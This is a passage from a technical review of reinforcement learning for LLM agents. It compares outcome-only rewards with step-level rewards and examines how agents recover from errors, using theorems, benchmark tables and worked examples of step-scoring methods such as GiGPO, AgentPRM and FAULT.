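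Their method searches a set 𝓡 of candidate reward models for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. A standard algorithm can then use those estimates as if they were real step rewards. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, let *J*(π) be its true expected reward, and let *Ĵ*(π) be the estimate from the fitted step rewards. Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy,

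$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. *C*(π) measures how well the logs cover the policy:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{log}}_h(s,a)}$$

Here *d* is the probability that an attempt is in state *s* at step *h* and takes action *a*. *C* is therefore the largest ratio, across all moves, of how often the policy makes a move to how often the logged attempts made it.

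Methods that use a reward for every step already need data in proportion to *C*. Using only the total reward adds at most a polynomial factor in *H*, which is what Jia and colleagues mean when they call outcome supervision no harder than process supervision. That factor can still be large. Keeping the bound constant when tasks grow from 20 steps to 200 takes 1,000 times as many attempts, although the bound is a worst case and real learners may need fewer.

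A reward model could overrate one step, underrate another and still get the total right, so it is surprising that totals provide so much information about individual steps. The proof relies on attempts that pass through the same state. If logged attempts reach that state by several routes and leave by several others, an overestimate on one route into the state would have to be offset by an underestimate on every route out, which is possible only if all the routes in have nearly the same error.

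Single moves are much easier to cover than whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the logged agent chooses at random, and the state at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. A policy that always chooses correctly makes each right move twice as often as the logged agent, so *C* is 2, but it produces the perfect attempt about a million (2²⁰) times as often.

### What coverage means for error states

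For recovery, coverage means that the logs must contain the repair. Suppose a good policy enters an error state and repairs it in 5% of its attempts, while the logged agent did so in 0.05%. Then *C* is at least 100, and the bound requires at least 100 times as much data as at *C* = 1. If no logged attempt contains the repair, *C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Step labels on the same logs would not help, because there would be no repair steps to label.

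The theorem is also weaker for language agents than it first appears. An agent acts on its whole history, so its state is the full text so far. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of single moves then reduces to coverage of whole attempts, because the last state contains everything that came before. In the 20-step example, *C* would be about a million instead of 2. Two attempts that leave a database in the same condition still end in different states if only one history includes a failed query.

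The theorem is also limited because it counts only the true reward of each step as process supervision, which it compares with the attempt's total reward. In a pass-or-fail task, the reward is zero at every step but the last, so the two kinds of data are identical and the equivalence is trivial. A person's verdict that step 7 was a mistake adds information that the attempt's final grade lacks. The theorem doesn't cover such verdicts, so it doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

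Jia and colleagues analyse step scores that estimate later success. If each step's reward is its advantage under some fixed policy, the best policy stays the same, because an agent's advantages add up, on average, to its improvement over that fixed policy. If the reward is instead the expected return after the step, training can favour a policy whose true reward falls short of the best policy's by at least a third of the maximum reward, because adding up these values counts the same future success at every step.

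### When step feedback is exponentially better

GRPO collects its own attempts during training, which the result for logged data doesn't cover. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study this case and give an algorithm that comes within ε of the best policy after roughly

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where *d* measures the complexity of the functions it has to learn. *C*_cov, the coverability of the task, is the coverage coefficient that the best possible dataset would have for all candidate policies at once. When it is small, Chen and colleagues describe outcome rewards as almost statistically equivalent to step rewards.

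Their algorithm explores deliberately by following whichever policy looks best under the most favourable estimates that still fit the data, which leads it into states it has rarely visited. GRPO samples only actions the model is already likely to take, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that never tries the repair.

Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from step rewards can take exponentially fewer attempts than learning from their total. They construct two-step problems in which the learner already knows how actions change the state but must discover step rewards that depend on *d* unknown numbers. About *d*²/ε² attempts are enough to come within ε of the best policy with step rewards, but with only the total, the number grows exponentially with *d*, even if the learner needs only a three-in-four chance of coming within 0.1 of the best policy. Because the problems have only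 two steps, task length can't explain the gap. Seeing only the sum makes an easy estimation problem as hard as a known search problem in which almost every choice gives the same reward.

Some repairs resemble such a search. For example, a service might start only if ten on-off settings are all correct. A learner that sees only whether the service starts may have to try all 1,024 combinations. If a program checks each setting, the learner needs two attempts, one to see which settings are wrong and one with those flipped. With a final score that counts the correct settings, like the one in T1, the learner needs about a dozen attempts, because it can flip one setting at a time and watch the count. In this example, a more detailed final score eliminates most of the extra attempts without any step rewards.

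### The argument for wider exploration

Pu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards have a poor reputation on long tasks because developers make too few attempts per task and update the model in ways that leave it with a narrow range of behaviour. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. The reward was 1 if the final state passed every hidden test and 0 otherwise. In each of 90 training steps, the model attempted each of 90 tasks 32 times, for a total of 2,880 attempts per task. Training took about 2,690 GPU-hours and raised the model's success rate on new tasks from 22.8% to 79.5%.

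They then retrained the model several times, changing one part of the recipe each time.

| Change to the recipe | Success on new tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% | −17.4 |

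These results support part of the argument. Partial credit brought no benefit once groups were large, and the hardest tasks, which earlier work had dropped as harmful, were useful. But each row is a single training run, and Pu and colleagues treat the 1.8-point difference as only suggestive. The run with groups of eight also made a quarter as many attempts, and Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal numbers of attempts the most important missing check on their central claim.

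The partial-credit variant also grades only the final state, so the experiment tests a more detailed outcome reward and doesn't compare outcome rewards with step rewards. No run combined partial credit with groups of eight, where the argument implies it would help most.

The AppWorld tasks were also within the model's reach from the start. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten training steps. An agent with a 5% pass rate needs about 32 attempts for an 80% chance that the group contains both a pass and a failure. It needs about 161 at a pass rate of 1% and 1,609 at 0.1%. If it never passes, as on a task with no legitimate solution, no number of attempts is enough.

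Wider exploration also depends on accurate grades. A binary reward can count a server crash as a failure, just as it would a mistake by the agent. Similar runs levelled off near 47% before Pu and colleagues stabilised their servers, and comparable runs reached 73–74% afterwards. This gain is larger than any in the table, though they could not determine how much of it came from reducing false failures.

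Pu and colleagues' SWE-bench run departed slightly from pass-or-fail grading. An attempt that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch got −0.2 instead of 0, so rewards could still differ within a group of failed attempts. They limit their conclusion to tasks in which an agent runs code and a program can check the result.

Other experiments suggest that the conclusion may not extend much further. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, a reward for complete success was competitive but not the best at any model size. The most detailed reward worked best for the 7-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner, but the resulting model did worse on other kinds of tasks than it had before reinforcement learning.

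Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a video-editing agent on four types of task. Outcome-only GRPO was competitive on the three shorter types. On the longest, which took more than 60 turns on average, it scored 0.201, compared with 0.293 when they added step rewards early in training and then phased them out. The final score on these tasks was a judge's rating between 0 and 1, so groups in which every attempt received the same score were probably rare. A more likely cause is that it was hard to work out which turns had contributed to the rating, and larger groups would reduce that problem only by averaging over more attempts.

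## What outcome-only training does to recovery, as measured

In theory, a final grade strengthens a repair that the agent already makes some of the time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested what happens in practice. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with an outcome reward and 16 attempts per task. They then compared each trained model with the base model it started from, mainly on four tasks:

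- In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes a program, sees the results of its unit tests, and can revise it, for up to 10 turns.
- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid map to reach a goal, with up to 70 moves.
- In BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard), the agent carries out requests by calling software functions, with up to 24 turns.
- In InterCode-SQL, the agent answers questions by querying a database, much like the shop agent, with up to 10 turns.

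### The same state, before and after training

Success rates alone can't show whether training improved repair, because the base and trained models make different mistakes and end up in different states. Zhu and colleagues therefore collected intermediate states, half from each model's attempts. They gave both models each state with its full history, sampled 16 next actions from each model, and compared the actions' average quality.

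This requires a reliable score for a single action, which two of the tasks provide. On DeepCoder-MT, the score is the share of unit tests that the next program passes. On FrozenLake, the map is known, so a program can work backwards from the goal to compute the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. The main comparisons used the 4-billion-parameter model.

The trained model did better than the base model in fewer than half of these ordinary states, and its average quality was no higher. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the comparison right after an injected error. On FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the resulting state if the agent was farther from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, a 1.7-billion-parameter model edited the agent's program, and they kept the edit if the program then passed fewer tests. After these errors, the trained model did better about two times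 in three.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Injected-error states where the trained model chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model's success rate from error states | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success rate from error states | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The BFCL test used 191 partial attempts that each ended in a real failed tool call, 100 from the base model and 91 from the trained model. Each model had one action to correct each call. The trained model corrected 79 calls (41.4%) and the base model corrected 52 (27.2%). In one example, the trained model removed an argument that the function didn't support. Repeating the call would have produced the same error.

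The base model's 27.2% repair rate fits the theory. How strongly training reinforces a repair depends on *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is how often the agent already makes it. At 27.2% that factor is 0.20, close to its maximum of 0.25, so training on the final grade had plenty of successful corrections to reinforce.

### How far the injected errors can be trusted

Zhu and colleagues describe their injected errors as proxies, and the DeepCoder-MT results are a reason to be cautious about them. An attempt presumably ends once a program passes every test, so nearly every state after the first turn would follow a failed program, and most of the "ordinary" states would be error states too. The trained model had no advantage on those natural failures, only on code that another model had damaged. A fault planted in a partly working program may be easier to repair than the fault that stopped the agent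 from solving the problem.

The FrozenLake errors have a different limitation. The best move from a square doesn't depend on how the agent got there, although a wrong move stays in the agent's history and leaves it farther from the goal. The trained model may have learned to ignore its own bad moves, which is useful but narrower than diagnosing a fault.

The success rates from error states don't measure repair alone either, since the trained model also completes more tasks when it starts from the beginning. BFCL provides the cleanest evidence because the agents made the errors themselves, although it covers only one action after each failure.

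### What happens when turns run out

Repairing an error uses up turns, so an agent that relies on repairs should solve fewer tasks when turns are limited. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving each model eight attempts per task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeded within the turn limit. They told the models how many turns remained.

| Task | Model size | A quarter of the turns: base → trained | All turns: base → trained |
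|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT | 4B | 34.0% → 29.2% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 8B | 42.8% → 31.5% | 56.8% → 66.5% |
| FrozenLake | 4B | 30.3% → 28.7% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| FrozenLake | 8B | 34.0% → 31.9% | 58.5% → 78.0% |
| BFCL | 4B | 3.0% → 2.5% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| BFCL | 8B | 4.8% → 3.8% | 37.8% → 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 4B | 23.1% → 23.1% | 33.5% → 46.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 8B | 29.8% → 27.0% | 40.8% → 49.4% |

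The trained model won every comparison when it had all its turns, but it never won and usually lost when it had only a quarter of them. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks need more turns than the tightest limit allows, but this can't explain the whole pattern. An agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL task with its first submission, and the largest loss, 11.3 points, was on DeepCoder-MT.

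The reversal happened only under the tightest turn limit. With half the turns, the trained models were ahead in all eight comparisons. Accurate step rewards reduced the problem on FrozenLake, and BudgetMix, which varies the turn limit during training, reduced it on all four tasks.

### First choices during training

Zhu and colleagues also measured how the quality of single actions changed during training. They fixed a pool of 512 states from the base model's attempts and sampled eight actions per state at each checkpoint. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. Results on FrozenLake showed the same tendency.

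Part of this fall may come from how the states were chosen. As training changes the agent, it encounters histories like the base model's less often, so the pool becomes less representative of its own work. The matched-state comparison avoids this problem by taking half its states from each model. It also found no general improvement in single actions, which is a weaker finding than a steady decline.

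Another analysis measured how probable the trained model's behaviour was under the base model. On Terminal-Bench, the base model assigned the trained model's actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Yet whole successful attempts by the trained model were far more probable under the trained model than under the base model. Zhu and colleagues infer that training made the agent better at combining steps it could already take. This agrees with the theory, but the first measurement covers only actions, while the second also covers the agent's written reasoning and adds up small differences over many turns.

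### Why a first answer can stall

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, offer an explanation for why repair can improve while first choices do not. Their agent answers a question about a video from a limited set of frames, then decides whether to fetch more frames and revise its answer. Suppose the first answer is right with probability *a*, revision repairs a share ρ of wrong answers, and it spoils a share δ of right ones. The chance that the final answer is right is then

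$$a(1-\delta) + (1-a)\rho = \rho + (1-\rho-\delta)\,a$$

When only the final answer is rewarded, an agent that is better at fixing its mistakes has less incentive to be right the first time. If revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, raising first-answer accuracy by 10 points raises final accuracy by 6.5 points. If revision corrects 80% of wrong answers and still makes 5% of right ones wrong, the same improvement raises final accuracy by only 1.5 points.

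The formula can explain why first answers stop improving, but not why they get worse, because a better first answer still increases the expected reward as long as ρ + δ is less than one. Lin and colleagues suggest that first answers get worse because the model uses the same parameters for answering and revising, so updates that improve revision can disturb its first answers.

In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning barely changed first-answer accuracy on three video benchmarks (−0.1, 0.0 and −0.4 points), while the gain from revision grew by 0.8, 2.3 and 4.0 points. However, each configuration was run only once, and what was described as outcome training included a bonus for correcting a wrong answer. The agent therefore received a higher reward for correcting a mistake than for being right throughout, which would not happen with a plain outcome reward.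 Rewarding the first answer separately raised its accuracy on one benchmark by only 0.7 points, so the reward design explains at most part of the lack of improvement.

### Reflection without new evidence

Studies of reasoning without tools find the opposite pattern. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. These models write out long working before they answer. The researchers used another language model to find every point where the working reached a candidate answer, and counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

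Over 90% of reflections kept the same answer or replaced a correct candidate with another correct one, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. The contribution from later reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

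The contrast with agents comes partly from the way Kang and colleagues count. If a model makes an algebra mistake and fixes it before reaching its first candidate answer, they count the repair towards first-answer accuracy. The 2% figure also includes reflections on answers that were already right, so it isn't a recovery rate. A closer equivalent is the chance that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that they fine-tuned, this was between 3.6% and 5.9%. It didn't improve when they increased the share of training examples containing a successful correction from none to all.

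Most later studies also find that reflection seldom changes an answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) finds that when reasoning models recheck their work, they overwhelmingly confirm their earlier results.

 

*FoE* (2026) follows errors through successive solutions to the same problem. In the later solutions, most responses to an error were fake corrections (64.2%), which change the wording but keep the faulty logic, or refusals to correct (31.1%). *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) concludes that the outcome reward needs a second reward for the quality of reflection.

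*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) estimates a model's chance of reaching the right answer from successive points in its reasoning. In successful attempts, self-corrections were rare, but some changed that chance substantially.

New evidence probably explains much of the remaining difference between reasoning models and agents. The video agent repaired 6.2% of its wrong answers when it reviewed frames it had already seen, and about 26% when it fetched new ones. The agent chose which approach to use for each question, so the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. Explicit signs of an error also seem to help. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports 124 successful corrections in six models without special training for long reasoning. Of these, 108 followed an explicit sign of an error, such as a contradiction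 or a failed check, and 16 came from doubt alone. A failed tool call gives an agent such a sign without any need for reflection.

### When the feedback itself misleads

Tool results can also make recovery harder. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCeedRL*, describe a vicious circle in which a vague search returns irrelevant pages, which stay in the agent's history and make the next search worse. To test this, they gave two models the same questions with either a commercial search engine or a noisier local tool that searches Wikipedia. Both models did worse with the noisier tool on all three benchmarks, and Qwen3-8B lost more accuracy than the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

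The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a misleading history. A tool limited to Wikipedia may lack some of the answers, and a larger model may already know more of them. The experiment also compares two different models, so it can't show whether outcome training makes an agent more or less resistant to noise.

A second experiment changes the history more directly: a critic scores each step as the agent works, and the agent goes back and replaces any step with a low score. On unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 47.1% to 69.2% when it acted as its own critic, without further training. The agent could evidently recognise many bad steps that it would otherwise not have recovered from. The gain came from both better actions and a cleaner history, and the procedure generated about 2.5 times as much text per attempt.

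### Recovery in computer-use agents

Zhu, Lin, Gao and their colleagues tested agents built on small models, mostly on short tasks. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied larger commercial and open models operating browsers and desktop applications. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs with 1,403 errors. Two language models annotated the runs, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counts as recovered only if the record shows that the agent resolved it. Repeated failed attempts to repair an error count as part of that error, but if it recurs after a successful repair, it counts as a new one.

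By this definition, the agents recovered from 725 errors, or 52%. The rate was 54.8% on desktop and browser tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks, where the agent used GPT-5. The web records had no screenshots, so some of that difference may come from repairs that the annotators couldn't confirm.

Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on OSWorld tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 steps. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For example, an agent might stop switching between two product pages and buy the right one without noting that it had been repeating itself.

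| Model on OSWorld tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

The per-run figures follow from the counts that Duan and colleagues report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recovery rate, but Kimi K2.5 left slightly fewer errors unrepaired because it made fewer errors overall. Ranking agents by recovery rate alone can therefore put them in the wrong order.

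On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. The newer model is clearly better at recovery, but we can't attribute this to outcome rewards from this comparison, since the two models may differ in data, size and every stage of training.

Agents also finished tasks more often when they recovered from every error, but not when they recovered from only some. Among the 727 runs with errors, they finished 60.0% of tasks with full recovery, 18.0% with partial recovery, and 20.6% with no recovery. One unresolved error may be enough to ruin a task, as the 20-step calculation assumes. But a run with partial recovery has at least two errors, so it is also more likely to involve a hard task. Some errors must have been harmless, since agents finished a fifth of the tasks in which they recovered from none.

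Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from repairs within a run. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. A simpler explanation is that some types of error are easy. An agent that has repaired one wrong click has shown that it can repair wrong clicks, whether or not it learned from the repair.

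### Predicting which errors will recover

If agents recover from half of their errors unaided, interrupting them at every error wastes effort and may disrupt a repair in progress. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that estimates, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It uses the task's goal and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. Classifiers trained on past errors look for patterns that preceded recovery, and a language model estimates how hard the current error is to repair. A final stage combines the two, with weights that depend on the agent's model.

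On 238 errors from tasks kept out of training, ReCoF's predictions of whether the agent would recover were right 73.8% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.1% for Kimi K2.5. Judging from the published scores, always predicting recovery would have been right about 56%, 63% and 67% of the time. ReCoF identified 75%, 64% and 59% of the errors that the agents never resolved, so an overseer relying on it would miss the rest.

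For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF did only slightly better than asking a language model for a prediction, leading by 1.3 points on a score that weights both outcomes equally. It led by 4.8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.3 for Kimi K2.5. Duan and colleagues didn't test whether acting on the predictions helps agents finish more tasks. ReCoF also starts from errors that annotators had already found, so anyone using it on a live agent would first need a way to detect errors.

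## How steps are scored, and what a score says about a repair

A step score can flag errors as an agent makes them, and training can use it as a reward. A drop at the faulty step is enough to flag an error, but a score that teaches repair must also rank a good repair above the agent's other options in the same error state. It must also not give the agent more total reward for making and repairing an error than for avoiding it.

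Suppose the shop manager asks the agent to update a list of prices, and the agent has a 0.6 chance of succeeding. It deletes a table it still needs, and the chance falls to 0.2. It then restores most of the table from a backup, and the chance rises to 0.5. The main ways of scoring steps give very different results for the deletion and the restoration.

### Labels that stop at the first error

Lightman and colleagues asked people to label each step of a mathematical solution as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it moves the solution forward. A neutral step meets every condition except the last, and all other steps are negative. A repair could receive a positive label under these rules, but annotators stopped at the first negative step, so they never reached a repair that came after it.

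Stopping at the first mistake made the comparison with outcome labels cleaner. An outcome label already shows that a wrong solution contains a mistake, so the step labels added only its location. Stopping early also saved work, but it left many steps unlabelled. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, and nearly all the others contained a mistake after which the annotators could have continued.

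About 5% of the labels came from an earlier phase with a different procedure. Annotators judged several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a good one. If every candidate was bad, annotators could write their own. This replaced the mistake instead of repairing it, so the next step still followed steps without mistakes.

A PRM trained on these labels can learn to recognize a first mistake, which an agent must do before it can fix one. But the labels contain no examples of good or bad responses to a mistake, so the model's score for the restored table would be extrapolated from steps that followed no mistake. Lightman and colleagues also cut off the labels at the first error when they used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones.

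Correctness can also be the wrong standard for judging an agent's steps. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that clicks the wrong button and immediately returns with the back button. The click was a poor choice, but it did little harm. Another agent leaves the page where it wants to post a comment because it has to log in first, a necessary step that seems to lead away from the goal.

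### Combining the scores of a repaired attempt

Choosing between finished attempts with a PRM requires combining each attempt's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores and also tested taking the minimum. Both rules penalise a repaired attempt because it still contains a wrong step.

| Attempt | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
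| Error, no repair | 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 | 0.090 | 0.10 |
| Error, then repair | 0.95, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.086 | 0.10 |

The minimum step score is the same with and without the repair. The product of the step scores is slightly lower with the repair, because it adds another factor below 1. The choice of scoring rule made little difference when selecting from 1,860 solutions to each mathematics problem. The four variants tested picked a correct solution 77.4% to 78.2% of the time.

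AgentPRM uses the score of the last step instead. That score estimates the chance of success at the end of the attempt, so an error that the agent has fully repaired no longer lowers it.

### What a judge looks for

A judge model is a language model that reads an attempt and marks or rates its steps. It has no fixed formula, so how it treats repairs depends on its instructions. Li and Cai's judge marks every explicit error, and would mark the deletion whether or not the agent restored the table. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a judge to find the earliest step in a failed attempt that, if corrected, would most likely have led to success. That judge should skip an error the agent had already repaired.

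Neither judge gives credit for a repair. A prompt elsewhere in *My FAULT* lists "wasted retries" among the errors that a successful attempt may contain. A judge given that instruction must decide whether a retry was wasted or sensible, and may penalise an agent for persisting with a repair that eventually worked.

### Estimating the chance of success

Monte Carlo estimation scores a step by what happens afterwards. The agent continues *N* times from the state that the step produced, and the score is the share of continuations that succeed:

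$$\hat Q(s_t, a_t) = \frac{\text{successful continuations}}{N}$$

The deletion would score about 0.2 and the restoration about 0.5. The restoration scores higher than a useless retry, which would stay near 0.2, but lower than a routine step taken before the deletion, because the agent is still less likely to succeed than it was then. Raw success estimates therefore reflect both the quality of a step and the state in which the agent took it.

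A cruder version, which Xi, Liao and colleagues describe as common in earlier work, gives a step a score of 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. With eight continuations, the deletion would score 1 about 83% of the time and the restoration 99.6% of the time. Most errors that the agent can sometimes repair would get the same score as correct steps.

The finer version needs many continuations. With eight from each state, the measured difference between 0.2 and 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.23. Reducing that error to half the true gain of 0.3 takes about 18 continuations per state.

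Each continuation must also start from the same state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a problem when an agent sends an email or deletes a file, because no one can return the environment to its earlier state. Monte Carlo estimates are therefore hardest to get for the least repairable errors.

### Promise and progress

AgentPRM trains a model to predict both the chance of success after each step, which Xi, Liao and colleagues call *promise*, and the change since the previous step, which they call *progress*. If *M*ₜ is the prediction after step *t* and Q̂ₜ is its label, the loss for that step is

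$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat Q_t\right)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\right]^2$$

where β sets the weight of progress. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 after the deletion and 0.4 after the restoration. Both predictions are off by only 0.1, a squared error of 0.01 each. But the predicted gain from the repair is 0.1 instead of 0.3, a squared error of 0.04. The second term therefore pushes the model to get the size of a repair right.

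AgentPRM avoids extra continuations by building its labels from existing attempts. It combines the final result with the model's own predictions for later steps, which is a form of temporal-difference learning. The labels take less compute to produce, but errors in those predictions carry over into them.

Progress is −0.4 for the deletion and +0.3 for the restoration. Xi, Liao and colleagues show that progress equals the advantage if each action has only one possible result. Real tools are less predictable. If the backup server is down, a sensible attempt to restore the table makes no progress, so the agent gets no credit for it.

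### Comparing actions from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which needs no scoring model. GiGPO finds states that occur more than once in a group of attempts, then compares the actions the agent took from each state.

If an attempt of *T* steps ends with reward *R*, the action at step *t* has a discounted return of γ^(T−t)*R*, where γ is slightly below 1. Its step advantage *A*ˢ is that return minus the average return of all actions from the same state, with an optional division by the standard deviation. As *State2State* (2026) writes it, GiGPO adds this to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt, *A*ᴱ:

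$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

The weight ω determines how much the comparison between steps counts.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another, it moves to the next page of results instead and fails. If γ is 0.95, the purchase comes one step after the agent opens the right item, and the optional division is left out, the three choices compare as follows.

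| Choice on the results page | Steps until purchase | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | never | 0 | −0.60 |

Choosing the wrong item ranks below choosing the right one only because it delayed the purchase by two steps. It still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered and the other attempt failed. That is reasonable for a mistake that is easy to fix.

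The repair, going back from the wrong item, gets a step advantage of zero because only one attempt visited that item's page, so there is nothing to compare it with. GiGPO can rank repairs only if the agent reaches the same error state more than once and responds differently. Feng and colleagues note that agents often revisit states because of loops and ineffective actions, so some error states recur.

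*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that GiGPO also needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same. In the example, both visits to the results page count as one state, although the agent had seen the wrong item before the second visit. Ignoring the history makes matches far more common. However, an agent that has used up most of its turns is less likely to succeed than one on the same page that has just started.

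GiGPO provides no training signal when every attempt fails, because all the returns are zero, but when every attempt passes it can still score faster routes higher than slower ones. In the ALFWorld training runs reported in *My FAULT*, 72% of groups had usable contrast under GiGPO, compared with 41% under GRPO.

### What training has already changed

Oh and colleagues obtain a step score from two versions of a model, one from after reinforcement learning and a reference version from before it. They call the score *progress advantage*:

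$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Suppose that after the deletion, the reference model restores the table 40% of the time and the trained model 60%. The restoration then scores +0.41β. If the only alternative is a useless retry, the retry scores −0.41β.

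Unlike raw success estimates, the score compares actions within one state, so a good repair in a nearly hopeless attempt can score as well as a good step in an easy one. Oh and colleagues prove that the ratio equals the advantage exactly, even when tool results are unpredictable, but only if the trained model is the best possible one under its penalised objective.

Real training stops short of that, so a sound repair that the agent never tried may score near zero, or get an arbitrary score from side effects of other updates. The scores also carry little signal if the reference model is too similar to the trained model, and mostly reflect unrelated changes if it is too different. Oh and colleagues tried several ways of combining token scores into step scores and picked the best for each task, which may make the method look better than it is.

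### The agent's own diagnosis

*My FAULT* introduces FAULT, a training method in which the agent diagnoses its own attempts. The agent first learns to do this from examples written by a stronger model. During reinforcement learning, it reads each finished attempt and its result, then writes three diagnoses. For each error, a diagnosis must give a type from a fixed list, a step number and an exact quote from that step. A program discards any entry whose quote does not match the step.

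FAULT then sets a price for each type of error by comparing passing and failing attempts at the same task. Types that are more common in failures cost more, so an error that agents usually repair should be cheap. For an attempt of *T* steps with *n*ₖ errors of type *k* at price *w*ₖ, the total penalty is, in simplified form,

$$P = \lambda \min\left(1, \sum_k w_k \frac{n_k}{T}\right)$$

where λ sets the strength. FAULT caps the penalty at 90% of the reward gap between success and failure, then divides it among the faulty steps in proportion to the prices of their errors.

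A repair earns no bonus, but it avoids a penalty if the diagnosis is right. In one ALFWorld attempt, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it on a side table. The agent tried to heat the tomato three times without effect, then examined it, found it was still cold, and heated it properly. The attempt received a reward of 10 and a total penalty of 5.52. The three failed tries received 89% of the penalty, but the examination that led to the repair received 10%. The quote check can confirm that the quoted words appear in the step, but not that the step was a mistake.

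Unlike GiGPO, FAULT can learn from groups in which every attempt fails. In these groups, steps without a penalty get a small positive advantage because they score above the average step. A sound repair gets the same small advantage as any other unpenalized step. FAULT's diagnoses distinguished between attempts in 95% of groups, but the penalties it applied did so in only 85%, because training gradually reduces λ to zero.

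FAULT also penalised mistakes in 62% of successful attempts. This could discourage the tool errors that go unpenalised in outcome-only training, but an agent might also learn to avoid useful experiments if a diagnosis mistakes them for errors.

| Score | Work for a 20-step attempt | Deletion | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels to the first error | A person reads up to the first mistake | Negative | No label |
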